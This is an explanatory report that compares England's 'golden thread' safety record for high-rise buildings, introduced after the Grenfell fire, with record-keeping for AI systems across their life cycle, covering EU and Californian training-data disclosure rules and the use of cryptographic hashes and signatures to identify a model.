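# Keeping a continuous safety record for AI systems from design to decommissioning

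## The problem of lost safety information in buildings and AI

A safety record is a set of documents that the people in charge of something hazardous can use to find out how it was built, what tests it passed and what has changed since. Since October 2023, the law in England has required a digital safety record for tall residential buildings, usually called the golden thread. It must cover the building from the first designs through the years when people live there. Parliament passed the Act that led to this requirement after the fire at Grenfell Tower in west London on 14 June 2017, which has an official death toll of 72.

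AI systems raise a similar problem. One company trains a model, another adapts it, a third deploys it, and safety information often stays with whoever learned it first. No known law or proposal applies the English building regime to AI by name, so the comparison is an analogy with no legal standing. It is still useful because the building industry had rules for years that required people to hand over safety information, and there is now an extensive public record of how those rules failed.

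### What was missing at Grenfell

Grenfell Tower, finished in 1974, was a block of 25 storeys including its basement. The Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea owned it, and a separate company, the Tenant Management Organisation, ran it for the council. A refurbishment that ended in 2016 had covered the concrete with insulation boards and aluminium panels, and the panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* (2019), the public inquiry's account of the night, traces the fire to an electrical fault in a fridge-freezer on the fourth floor. The first emergency call came at 00.54. By 01.27 the flames had climbed the new cladding to the roof, and within three hours of entering the cladding they had enveloped the building. (The inquiry counts 71 deaths from the fire itself. The figure of 72, which the UK government's *Grenfell Tower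 Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response One Year On* gives, takes in a resident who escaped and died seven months later.)

The panels were the main reason the fire spread as it did, and better records on the night would not have slowed their burning. But the inquiry also found that people who needed facts about the tower did not have them. The London Fire Brigade kept a database of building risks that any crew could open at an incident, but its entry for Grenfell held almost nothing an incident commander could use. The information was many years old and took no account of the refurbishment. Some basic facts were wrong and others were missing. There were no building plans on site or in the database, and the brigade did not get any until around 08.00, about when the last survivor came out. The management company's emergency plan was fifteen years out of date, and nobody activated it. The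 council's plan relied on information that the company held, so it was also partly ineffective.

The harm done by these gaps is easy to overstate. The inquiry's chairman thought the lack of plans had not unduly hampered the firefighters, according to Propertymark's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry*, a summary by a property agents' association. The inquiry also found no evidence that the failings of the council, the management company, the police or the ambulance service that night caused any death or injury. Its gravest criticism of the response was that the fire brigade ordered an evacuation nearly an hour later than it should have. An order between 01.30 and 01.50 would probably have saved lives. A different kind of information did matter here, because the commanders had no training in the dangers of combustible cladding and there was no contingency plan for evacuating the tower.

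Some of the missing information had never existed, so a rule about keeping and handing over documents could not have preserved it. The management company, which was the client for the refurbishment, had sought one fire safety strategy for the tower as it stood and another for the tower after the works. The second was never finished, according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, and this left a significant gap in the expert advice.

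A written lesson also does not help if it never reaches the people who need it. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, killed six people, and the fire brigade reviewed in detail how it had handled emergency calls from trapped residents. One lesson was that operators must not assume crews will always reach the caller. The inquiry found that the operators on duty during the Grenfell fire eight years later did not know the danger of making this assumption, and gave callers assurances that had no good basis.

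After its first phase, the inquiry recommended that owners and managers of high-rise residential buildings be required by law to tell the fire service what their external walls are made of. WiredGov's *Grenfell*, a news notice of the report, lists the other recommendations in that group: owners should report any material change to the walls, supply up-to-date floor plans on paper and electronically, and keep a copy in a box on the premises. The UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026) acknowledges that some of the first-phase recommendations were still outstanding nearly seven years after they were made.

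### The Hackitt review

While the inquiry examined one building, the government asked Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer, to review building regulation as a whole. *Building a Safer Future* (Hackitt, 2018) reported almost unanimous concern about how the industry created, maintained and handed over fire safety information. Where records existed, they were often incomplete or on paper, and so inaccessible to the people who needed them. Owners could not tell whether builders had departed from the original design, and anyone planning a refurbishment struggled to work out how it would affect the safety of the existing building.

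Two of her examples illustrate this. On the Ledbury Estate in London, and in other tower blocks built from large concrete panels, there was no audit trail to show whether anyone had done essential safety work. When a door sold as resisting fire for 30 minutes failed a test early, the manufacturer's other doors of the same specification were hard to trace.

The review is useful beyond buildings because England already had rules on this. Hackitt's map of the old system shows a duty to hand fire safety information to the person responsible for the finished building. She also noted that builders did not have to follow the plans that building control had approved, so the approved drawings could describe a different building from the one that was built. She attributed the wider failure to ignorance of the rules, indifference, confusion over who was responsible, and penalties too small to deter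 anyone.

To address these problems, Hackitt recommended a digital record, named people with duties at each stage, points at which a project had to satisfy a regulator before continuing, and a formal process for changing approved plans. The people responsible for the building, rather than the regulator, would hold the record and have to transfer it whenever ownership changed. For older buildings with poor files, she recommended that owners write down what they did not know and how they planned to find out. She insisted that the parts depended on one another and that the government should not pick among them.

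### The Building Safety Act in outline

The *Building Safety Act 2022* put much of this into law and covers more buildings than Hackitt first proposed. She had suggested starting with residential buildings of ten storeys or more. The Act's "higher-risk buildings" are those in England that are at least 18 metres high or have at least seven storeys, and that contain at least two homes. Hospitals and care homes of that size count too, but only during design and construction.

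The UK government's *Government response to residents' voice, golden thread information* (2023) explains that the regime assigns duties to everyone who commissions, designs, builds or manages such a building, to make it clearer who is responsible for what. Before anyone moves in, these people are called dutyholders. They include the client, who commissions the work; the principal designer, who leads the design; the principal contractor, who leads the building work; and the other designers and contractors. BIMplus' *CLC publishes golden thread of information guidance*, a trade press report on the industry's own guidance, lists all of them among the people who need to know what information to create, update and share.

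Once the building is ready to live in, responsibility passes to one or more accountable persons. Section 72 of the Act, *Meaning of "accountable person"*, defines an accountable person, broadly, as whoever owns the common parts of the building or has a legal duty to repair them. *The Building Safety Act 2022*, by the law firm Kennedys, stresses that every occupied higher-risk building must have at least one clearly identifiable accountable person. Large blocks often have several, and each then keeps the information for its own part under the regulations on *Keeping information about higher-risk buildings*. The record of a single tower may therefore be split between organisations, which was part of the problem at Grenfell.

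The golden thread is the information these people need to show that the building complies with the regulations and to manage its fire and structural risks. *Implementing the golden thread for higher-risk buildings under the Building Safety Act* (Lockhart and Hayes, 2026) gives structural engineers a similar definition.

The gateways are the points at which a project comes before a regulator. Gateway one falls at the planning application, gateway two before construction starts and gateway three before residents move in. At the second and third the Building Safety Regulator, the body that the Act created to oversee these buildings, can refuse approval, and then the work or the occupation cannot lawfully begin. Gateways give people a reason to keep the record up, since a client who wants to start building, or to collect rent, has to produce the documents first. (They have also caused long delays.)

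### The life cycle of an AI system

To build an AI system, a developer first gathers text, images or recordings, much of it copied from the web and some bought or written to order, and filters out what it does not want. The developer then trains a model on this data. The models behind today's chatbots are very large sets of numbers, called weights, which training software adjusts a little at a time until the model becomes good at predicting the next fragment of text. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The developer then runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do and how it behaves, and decides whether to release it.

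Some developers release a model by selling access to it while keeping the weights on their own servers. Others release an open-weight model, which anyone can download, copy and alter. Either way, the developer usually publishes a model card or system card, which describes the model's origin, intended uses, test results and limits.

After a model's release, other organisations take over. One may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples from a particular field. Someone then has to integrate it by writing its standing instructions, connecting it to databases and other tools, adding filters, and designing the screen that staff will see. The result is an AI system, as distinct from a model. One model can be part of thousands of systems that behave differently, so a test of the model alone may be a poor guide to how any of them behaves. The organisation that uses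 the system in its own work is the deployer. The system may later change hands if the product, or the whole company behind it, is sold. Eventually somebody retires the system, or the developer withdraws the underlying model and the deployer has to find another.

The people who run an AI system may never have met the people who trained its model. The original developer knows what went into the data, which tests it ran, and what odd behaviour its staff noticed. A deployer two contracts later has only a user manual and a support address. Much of this information is lost for ordinary commercial reasons. Companies guard trade secrets, engineers change jobs, and service contracts rarely cover the history of the system being provided.

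Some of the problem is specific to AI. For old buildings without drawings, Hackitt could rely on intrusive surveys, in which somebody opens up a wall and looks. A model's weights allow little inspection of this kind. Outsiders can test how a model behaves, and researchers have extracted fragments of training data from some models, but nobody can reliably work out from the weights everything that went into a model, let alone what tests the developer ran. If the developer did not write a fact down, it may be lost permanently. The case for keeping a record is therefore stronger for AI than for buildings.

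The analogy is weaker in other respects. A building is a single object in a fixed place, whereas a model may exist in thousands of copies, each with a different owner, and legislators would have to specify which owner corresponds to the accountable person. A developer that hosts its own model can also change it overnight without the visible signs that alert neighbours to building work.

### The main AI laws

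The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest law affecting these records. It places its heaviest documentation duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which cover listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring as well as AI inside certain regulated products. An amendment of July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for the products. Separate duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025 and include giving information to companies that build on the model.

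In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. Signing it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet the Act's duties for these models. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It applies to developers of models trained with extremely large amounts of computing power, and it places the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

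### An invented example

The following case is entirely invented. A large developer in California trains a general-purpose model and releases it with a system card. A software firm fine-tunes the model on several years of letters in which family doctors refer patients to a hospital, so that it can sort new letters by specialty and urgency. A hospital group in an EU country buys the product and connects it to its appointment system. Two years later a larger company buys the software firm, and within months most of the engineers who did the fine-tuning have left. Three years after that, the hospital group retires the system.

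Whether the AI Act would treat this tool as high-risk depends on the details. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes the triage of emergency patients, and some medical software counts as high-risk under a separate rule, but a tool that only directed letters to the right clinic might fall under neither.

Suppose the developer knows its evaluations included very little medical text in the hospital's language. The software firm knows that nearly all its training letters came from adult clinics. The hospital's booking clerks know that on busy days nobody reads the letters the system marks as routine. Together, these facts could delay a sick child's urgent referral for weeks, and nobody knows all three.

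## What the building safety record must contain and how it must be kept

English building law deals with this kind of scattered knowledge by making one person, the client, set up the safety record before work starts. Regulation 31 of *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023* (the Procedures Regulations) sets out the client's duties during design and construction. Once people live in the building, the accountable persons take over and a different list of requirements applies. The two sets of rules overlap a good deal, but they differ on whether anyone has to keep old versions.

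### How the construction record grows

The client must first arrange for an "electronic facility" to hold the golden thread information, and must maintain it or have someone else do so. The regulation doesn't specify which software to use. Build UK's *Golden Thread* (2026), a guide from a construction industry body, confirms that no particular format is compulsory. It suggests that a shared digital model of the building may be a good basis for the record if the project already has one. The record can also be spread over several systems, which the housing ministry accepted in August 2023 after feedback from industry, according to GS1 UK's *DLUHC says ‘golden thread’ building information could be stored on multiple systems*. The client must also give designers and builders access so that they can add to the record themselves.

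The principal designer must give the client any existing designs before the application for building control approval (gateway two), and the client must add them to the record before construction begins. If the Building Safety Regulator approves the application, the client must also add, before construction begins, the fire statement submitted with the planning application, the approved plans, all other approved documents, and all recorded evidence that the design complies with the building regulations.

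A schedule to the Procedures Regulations specifies what the approved documents must cover. A construction control plan describes how the client will manage the work, check that people are competent and maintain the golden thread. A change control plan explains how the project will identify, assess and record departures from the approved design. The compliance statement gives the designer's reasons for thinking that each element of the building meets the rules. The fire and emergency file describes the risks the designers considered and the measures a future owner should adopt, including any assumptions about who will live in the building and how they will behave.

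Reasons and assumptions are worth writing down early because no survey can recover them later. A surveyor can open up a wall and identify the insulation, but can't tell from it why somebody thought it was acceptable, or that the escape plan relied on residents being able to walk downstairs unaided. The software firm in the hospital example had this kind of information about where its training letters came from. At Grenfell, the fire safety strategy for the refurbished tower was never finished. Today an application to build a new tower is not valid without a fire and emergency file.

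After work starts, particular events trigger additions:

- If the regulator approved the project on condition that the client supply or revise a document, the client adds that document once it has been provided or approved.
- If someone proposes a controlled change, the client adds the record of the proposal and the new version of any approved document it affects. If the change never happens, the client must add a note to that effect, so even an abandoned idea leaves a trace.
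- If a new principal designer or principal contractor takes over, the client adds the notice of the appointment and any statement that came with it.
- If a serious safety problem leads to a written report to the regulator, the client adds a copy.
- If the work is an emergency repair to an existing building, the client adds the notice of it.
- When the client is ready to apply for a completion certificate, the application and everything that will accompany it go in too.

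The client has a firm deadline before construction and another at completion, but for most events in between need only act "as soon as practicable". Builders are most likely to depart from the drawings during this period, and a client could fall some way behind without missing a fixed date.

Regulation 31 does not apply to minor exempt work on an existing building or to "scheme work", meaning jobs that an approved installer or outside inspector certifies. The certificates for scheme work are added to the record later, under the occupation rules.

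### Eight rules on quality

The client must also ensure that the golden thread information meets eight conditions. The regulation does not give a reason for each, but most of the failures they guard against are easy to identify.

- It must be in electronic form. Many of the records Hackitt found were on paper.
- The client must be able to transfer it electronically without losing or corrupting anything. Otherwise a new owner might receive a flat picture of a detailed digital model, with the fire rating of every door gone.
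- It must be accurate and up to date. The fire brigade's database entry for Grenfell was neither.
- It must be readable and intelligible to its intended readers, with any key they need. A drawing full of one contractor's private codes is little use to a fire officer. A commentary in the research journal Buildings & Cities noted that the earlier rules on handing over fire safety information had no standard format, and did not require the recipient to be competent to understand it.
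- The client must supply it as soon as reasonably practicable when the principal designer or principal contractor asks for it to meet their own legal duties. Without this rule, a builder might guess because the client's office was slow to reply.
- It must be secure from unauthorised access. An outsider could tamper with it, or use it to learn how to disable a safety system.
- Anyone who changes it must follow a procedure that records their name and the date. This makes it harder to rewrite a document quietly after an accident, and it also helps to sort out ordinary confusion over which copy is current.
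- Its language, terminology and definitions must be consistent, as far as is reasonably practicable. Someone searching for "fire door" will miss the ones filed as "FD30 doorset". A set of golden thread principles published by CIBSE, the building services engineers' institution, compares a well-organised record to a library and recommends standard terms for the benefit of people who work with several buildings.

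Accuracy is probably the hardest of these to achieve. The client's duty to ensure it is not limited to what is "reasonably practicable", yet many clients have to rely on their contractors for the facts. The other rules mostly concern form and access, so a false statement about a fire barrier can still be electronic, legible, secure and properly logged. The log attaches a name to the statement, which may make people more careful, but somebody still has to compare the statement with the wall. The Procedures Regulations require the regulator to arrange an inspection at the end of the job, before deciding whether to issue a completion certificate, but by then plasterboard may cover much of the work.

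Slightly different rules apply once the building is occupied. The *Explanatory Memorandum to the Higher-Risk Buildings (Management of Safety Risks etc) (England)* (2023), from the then housing ministry, DLUHC, distinguishes between "information" and "documents". A list of fire doors is information, while an engineer's report on the building's frame is a document. Accountable persons must keep both kinds of record electronically and securely, produce them on request, and log who changes them and when. The memorandum mentions further duties only for information, which must be accurate, intelligible, and transferable without loss. One likely reason for the distinction is that an owner cannot correct a report that somebody else signed. Under this distinction, an owner could hold a mistaken report without breaking the accuracy rule, although the separate duty to assess risks properly would still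 apply.

If an accountable person neglects these duties, the regulator can issue a compliance notice. Failing to comply with the notice without a reasonable excuse is an offence punishable by up to two years in prison.

### What owners must keep after people move in

The record-keeping duties for occupied buildings took effect on 16 January 2024. Davies, in *Grasp the thread*, puts the number of these buildings at 14,000 and expects the rules to encourage people to treat information as belonging to the building rather than to its owner. Under *The Higher-Risk Buildings (Keeping and Provision of Information etc.) (England) Regulations 2024*, owners must keep the 13 classes of information and 16 classes of documents that Schedule 1 lists. These fall roughly into seven groups.

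| Group | Information | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and approvals | Registration details; key building information; details from the latest application for a building assessment certificate | Registration certificate; papers from the latest certificate application; any refusal notice; current certificate |
| Design and construction | Design approach and standards; fire safety information from scheme work | Completion application and certificate; scheme work certificates; external wall record and floor plans; plans as first built and as now |
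| Safety measures | Fire safety measures and their locations; structural safety measures; evacuation strategy; information in the on-site box for fire crews | None |
| Risk assessments | None | Fire risk documents; structural assessments; other reports assessing building safety risks |
| Maintenance and management | Planned maintenance and latest inspection reports | Safety case report, repair records and management documents (a single class) |
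| Occurrences | Reports to the regulator and the owner's response | Arrangements for reporting |
| Complaints and residents | Complaints and their outcomes; information owed to residents | Logs of recurring complaints; documents owed to residents; contravention notices |

A building assessment certificate is the regulator's confirmation that the accountable persons are meeting their main duties, and lasts at most five years. The safety case report is the owners' account of the building's fire and structural risks and how they manage them. A contravention notice goes to a resident who is failing to meet their safety obligations. Where a building has several accountable persons, the principal accountable person, who is responsible for the structure and exterior, is also solely responsible for the identity and approvals group.

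The ministry intentionally kept the list fairly narrow. It consulted on the contents in 2022 and received 63 responses on them. Between 67% and 84% of respondents agreed with the specific items proposed and with limiting the record to information relevant to building safety risks. Build UK suggests a fuller file, arranged in layers for the end user. It would include photographs taken during construction, the names of product suppliers, and the location of any post-tensioned concrete, which contains stretched steel cables that a demolition crew needs to know about.

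Schedule 1 has no separate class for known gaps, although Hackitt wanted the owners of older buildings to record them. Build UK makes accountable persons responsible for identifying omissions, and an owner could use a risk assessment or the safety case report to note a gap. But a reader who finds no structural assessment on file may not be able to tell whether it was lost or never done.

### Keeping every version or only the latest

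Under regulation 31, the golden thread information includes previous versions of any updated document. After people move in, however, owners need to keep only the most up-to-date version of each item unless Schedule 1 specifies otherwise, according to DLUHC's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Higher-Risk Buildings (Keeping and Provision of Information etc.)* (2024).

There are exceptions. Owners should permanently keep any design information they have. They must keep plans of the building as it is now and as it was first built, and must obtain the original plans unless that is impossible. They must also keep an old structural assessment if it contains information that the newer one lacks and that they still need to manage risks. Owners keep records of repairs, complaints and serious occurrences for fixed periods.

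Suppose a smoke vent fails during a fire, and an investigator wants to know whether the owner had known for three years that it was faulty. The repair records should still exist, so the investigator can check whether anyone fixed it. The inspection report and fire risk assessment from three years earlier may be gone, because newer ones replaced them. The change log should show who replaced them and when, but it need not show what the old ones contained. The regulator's files may help, since the principal accountable person must notify the regulator of each revision to the safety case report, with an overview of the changes and the reasons for them. The investigator might therefore learn what the owner did about the vent without learning what anyone had told the owner about it.

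The construction record is much better for this purpose because an investigator can compare successive drawings, find when one product replaced another, and read the reasons people gave before anyone knew how things would turn out. But the file becomes bulky, and somebody may pick up the wrong version. A fire crew arriving at night, for example, wants one current floor plan. This is a reason to show the latest version first, but a weak reason to delete the others, since most document systems can hide old versions without destroying them.

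Some of the history can also disappear when the building is finished. The Procedures Regulations' list of what the client must hand over at completion includes the approved documents and the log of changes but does not mention earlier versions. Regulation 31 sets no period for keeping those versions afterwards. If the client was a company formed for that one project and its owners wind it up, they may be lost.

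The construction rule suits AI systems better because the developer of a hosted model can replace it several times a year, whereas the main structure of a tower may not change for decades. If the hospital group in the invented example kept only current documents, it might be unable to say how the system sorted letters in the month when a child's referral went astray.

### AI counterparts

The pairings below are this report's own analogy. Most classes in the building record have some counterpart in AI. The matches are weakest where the building record depends on an outside body's approval, because the developer of an AI system usually decides for itself whether the system is ready.

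| Building record | Nearest AI counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and key building information | Name and version of the system, its base model, its owner and its deployer | There is no general register of AI systems |
| Building assessment application, certificate or refusal | None for most systems; conformity assessment for high-risk systems under EU law | In many EU cases the provider assesses its own system |
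| Design approach and standards | Account of the training data, training method, intended uses and limits, often in a model card | Trade secrecy often leaves it incomplete |
| Plans as first built and as now | Saved copies of the original and current weights, instructions and settings | The deployer of a hosted model usually cannot obtain the weights |
| External wall record and floor plans | AI bill of materials (a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system) and a diagram of how they connect | A list of parts does not explain how the system behaves |
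| Completion application and certificate | The developer's release decision and the tests behind it | The developer usually approves its own release |
| Scheme work information and certificates | None; release notes for routine updates come closest | There is no comparable system of approved installers |
| Fire and structural safety measures | List of filters, access limits, monitoring and human checks, with the place of each in the system | Safeguards that a model learned in training are hard to locate or inspect |
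| Evacuation strategy and information for fire crews | Procedure for switching the system off and returning to manual work | There is no equivalent of the fire service to receive it |
| Fire, structural and other risk assessments | Evaluations, and a risk assessment for the particular use | Tests of the model alone may miss faults in the whole system |
| Safety case report and management documents | Safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use) | There is no general duty to write one |
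| Maintenance plans, repair records and inspection reports | Log of updates, repeat tests and monitoring results | A developer may change a hosted model without telling the deployer |
| Occurrence reports and reporting arrangements | Incident reports and the procedure for making them | Duties vary with the country and the type of system |
| Information and documents for residents | Instructions for staff and notices for people the system affects | Those people may not know that a system is in use |
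| Complaints and logs of recurring complaints | Log of complaints from users and others affected | Complaints to a deployer may never reach the developer |
| Contravention notices to residents | Warnings to users who break the terms of use | The company that sends them rarely shares them |

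## Recording training data and the identity of a model

Two model files with the same name and size can behave differently, and copies of a single model may have different names. The record of an AI system therefore has to start with an account of the data that shaped the model and a way to identify the exact model it describes. Legislators have concentrated on documenting the data. The tools for identifying models come mostly from software security, and using them is largely voluntary for developers.

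### What a later user needs to know about the data

If the hospital group in the invented example wants to use its letter-sorting system at a children's hospital, its staff should first find out about both the developer's original training data and the letters the software firm used to fine-tune the model.

- Where the data came from. Did the model learn from cases like the ones it will now meet? Nearly all the firm's letters came from adult clinics, so here the answer is no.
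- When somebody collected it. What has changed since? If the letters stop in 2023, the model may go on sending patients to a clinic that closed in 2024.
- What the developer filtered out. Could the model be weak on a subject because its developer removed it? A crude filter against pornography might also remove pages about sexual health, which would matter for gynaecology referrals.
- What licences cover it. Could a dispute over rights force the developer to withdraw the model and leave the hospital without its system at short notice?
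- Whether it includes personal data. Could the model repeat details about a real patient?
- What the developer knows to be missing. For which languages, age groups or illnesses should staff check the output themselves?
- Whether it overlaps with the tests. If the developer collected a web page that contained the test questions, the model may have learned the answers, and the results in its model card will look better than they should.

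If people labelled the data, it also helps to know who they were. *AI Model Passport* (Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) recommends recording the expertise and years of experience of the radiologists who outline tumours on scans, because poor outlines can produce a poor model.

A list of datasets leaves out the reasons for choosing them. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosure laws will not bring accountability while the practices, standards and rationales behind AI systems stay hidden. The building rules are better because they require the compliance statement to include the designer's reasons.

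Known gaps in the training data are probably the hardest item to record well. A developer can only record the gaps that somebody looked for, and nobody can read the trillions of words used to train a large model.

### What European and Californian law require

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more information about training data than it gives anyone else. Under Annex IV, the provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation that includes the origin, scope and main characteristics of the training datasets, and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned them. The provider does not have to publish any of this, and the duty to prepare it begins in December 2027 at the earliest.

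Annex XI sets similar requirements for general-purpose models and already applies. The provider must record the type and origin of the data, the number of data points, how it chose and filtered the data, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias. It must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, or to a national authority.

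Companies that build products on a general-purpose model get a shorter version under Annex XII, which covers the type and origin of the data and how the provider curated it. Organisations that use a high-risk system get instructions for use, which need to describe the training data only where appropriate. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from Annexes XI and XII unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

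Providers must publish a summary of the training content, and the open-source exemption does not cover this duty. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The provider must give the model's versioned name, any general-purpose model it is based on, the latest date of data collection and the languages covered. The provider must also name the large public datasets it used and list the web domains that supplied the most scraped content, which are the top 10% by volume or, for small companies, the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is fewer. If it licensed data from rights holders, it need only say so and state whether the data is text, images, audio or video.

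Providers report the amount of training data only in broad bands. For text, the bands are under a billion tokens (fragments of text), between a billion and ten trillion, and more than ten trillion. The largest dataset in the middle band could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. Maynard notes in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the developer xAI put Grok 4.5 in the top band for text, images, audio and video, and that the bands often group very different models together.

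The summary is mainly meant to help copyright owners and others enforce their rights, so the form requires providers to describe how they respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content, but not how they select data to make the model more capable. The European Commission also mentions safety-related uses, such as letting companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data was.

Two of the Commission's rules would suit a safety record. Each summary must have a version number and links to earlier versions, so a reader can follow its history. If the provider of a model from before August 2025 cannot recover some of the information, it should state what is missing and justify the gap. Hackitt recommended much the same for older buildings.

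When further training makes the summary out of date, providers must update it at six-month intervals, or sooner if the change is significant. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites, according to Public.Law's copy of the statute, *Civil Code section 3111*. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022. The first deadline was 1 January 2026, and the requirement applies again each time a developer makes a new system or a substantial modification available to Californians. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that "developer" includes anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, so a company that only fine-tunes somebody else's model may also have to publish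 documentation.

| Item | EU public summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Large public datasets by name; main web domains; general description of the rest | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Dates | Latest collection date; periods of web crawling | Collection period; dates of first use in development |
| Filtering | Removal of illegal content; respect for copyright opt-outs | Whether the developer cleaned or altered the data, and why |
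| Licences | Whether the provider licensed data from rights holders | Whether any data is under copyright, trade mark or patent; whether the developer bought or licensed it |
| Personal data | Whether the provider used its own users' data; general nature of other sources | Whether the datasets include personal information |
| Known gaps | Languages; regional and demographic features if readily available | No specific item |
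| Overlap with tests | No specific item | No specific item |

The Californian law may not survive in its present form, because xAI has challenged it in court. A federal judge refused to suspend enforcement against the company while the case continues. An appeal court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

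In the hospital example, these rules would do little to reveal the most important fact about the data, which is that the referral letters came from adult clinics. The large developer would publish a summary of its own data. The software firm would have to publish one only if its fine-tuning changed the model enough to make the firm the provider of a new general-purpose model, and a few years of referral letters would be very unlikely to do that. If the tool counted as high-risk, the firm would have to describe the letters in documentation that regulators could demand. Otherwise, the AI Act would not require the firm to tell anyone where the letters came from, though medical device law might.

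### How good the public summaries are

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin have tracked the EU summaries since the start. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). They assessed five from other sources, including a Microsoft document that was not labelled as a summary but looked like one. Where the form asks about the use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information."

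The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The lab knew of 39 summaries by 7 August. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a later, undated page by the lab, lists 80, along with 46 models that appear to need a summary and lack one. The prospect of fines probably explains much of the increase, though developers also released many new models over the same months.

The quality of the summaries has improved much less. The lab has given its best grades to small open projects, such as Switzerland's Apertus and those of the French company Pleias. Every summary it has graded from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness and a C or C+ for transparency.

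These grades come from 242 checks, each scored zero, half or full marks and weighted by importance. In the January exercise, one researcher scored each document and a second verified the scores. Blankvoort and colleagues treated optional fields as compulsory, so a middling grade does not prove that a provider broke the law. A bigger limitation is that the checks cover only the document, and an outsider has no practical way to confirm that a provider trained its model on the datasets it names.

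The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives examples of information missing from the published summaries. Most providers name Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages released in dated editions, but not the edition, so nobody can work out which pages the model was trained on. None had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the form calls for them. Some wording is vague, such as a statement that a company "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content.

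Some summaries do not make clear which models they cover. The AI Accountability Lab criticises Google for issuing one document for a family of models that it trained in significantly different ways. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for related models, and those summaries often differed in important ways.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright compliance, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

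### Tying a record to one exact model

Developers usually identify a model by its name and version number, which works only as long as nobody reuses them for different weights. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents with a standard formula, is a much stricter identifier. Anyone who applies the formula to the same file will get the same code.

SHA-256, a widely used formula, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. The code for the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop added, it begins ef537f25. Even a tiny change to a file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

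Suppose the software firm's fine-tuned model consists of three weight files. On release, the firm calculates a hash for each and writes the three hashes in a list. It then hashes the list, which gives it one short code for the whole model. A year later the hospital repeats the calculation on the files it is actually running. (The values below are invented, and show only the first eight characters.)

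| Item | Hash in the record | Hash the hospital calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Weight file 1 | 4b1e90c7 | 4b1e90c7 |
| Weight file 2 | 9c07d35a | 71fa6e08 |
| Weight file 3 | e2d5184f | e2d5184f |
| List of all three | 38ab60f1 | c9527d4e |

The second file has changed, so the hospital is not running the model that the record describes. It can no longer assume that the test results and the account of the training data apply. The hospital cannot tell from the hashes why the file changed. The firm may have retrained the model on newer letters and forgotten to update the record, the download may have been faulty, or an intruder may have tampered with the file.

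The mismatch also doesn't show how much the model's behaviour has changed. Altering one number among billions changes the hash as much as retraining the whole model would. Engineers often convert a model to less precise numbers so that it runs on cheaper machines, and this changes the hashes even if the model still sorts letters almost exactly as before. A sensible record would have a separate entry for the converted version, with a link to the original and a note of any repeated tests.

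A system can change even when its hashes match, because a hash covers only the files used to compute it. If a hospital administrator rewrites the system's standing instructions or turns off a filter, for example, the hash of the weights will stay the same. The firm should therefore also hash the instructions, settings and filters, and list them with the weights.

If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the customer never receives the weights and so can't hash them to identify the model. The customer can record the version name and the date of each use, but it has to trust the developer not to change the model without changing its name.

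### What a signature adds

Anyone who can replace a weight file can probably also replace the list of hashes next to it. A digital signature guards against this. The firm creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. It signs the list with the secret key. The hospital can use the public key to check that the signer held the secret key and that nobody has altered the list since.

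The signature therefore shows that the list came from the firm and has not been changed since it was signed, provided that the hospital can reliably confirm that the public key belongs to the firm, usually through a certificate from an organisation that both trust. The firm must also have kept its secret key safe, because a thief could use it to sign a false list that passed every check.

Signing a record makes it hard for the firm to deny later that it made the statements in it, which is useful to an investigator. Like the change log in the building rules, it may also make people more careful. But a signature does not show that the statements are true. If the firm falsely states that a third of its letters came from children's clinics and signs the record, the signature is still valid.

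The record of a fine-tuned model also needs a pointer to its base model, because most of the training data will be described there. The pointer ought to include the base model's hash as well as its name. Otherwise the base model's developer could replace the files under the same name, and a later reader would follow the link to the wrong description. (Plenty of information gets lost between base models and the models derived from them even when the link is correct.)

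### Bills of materials for AI

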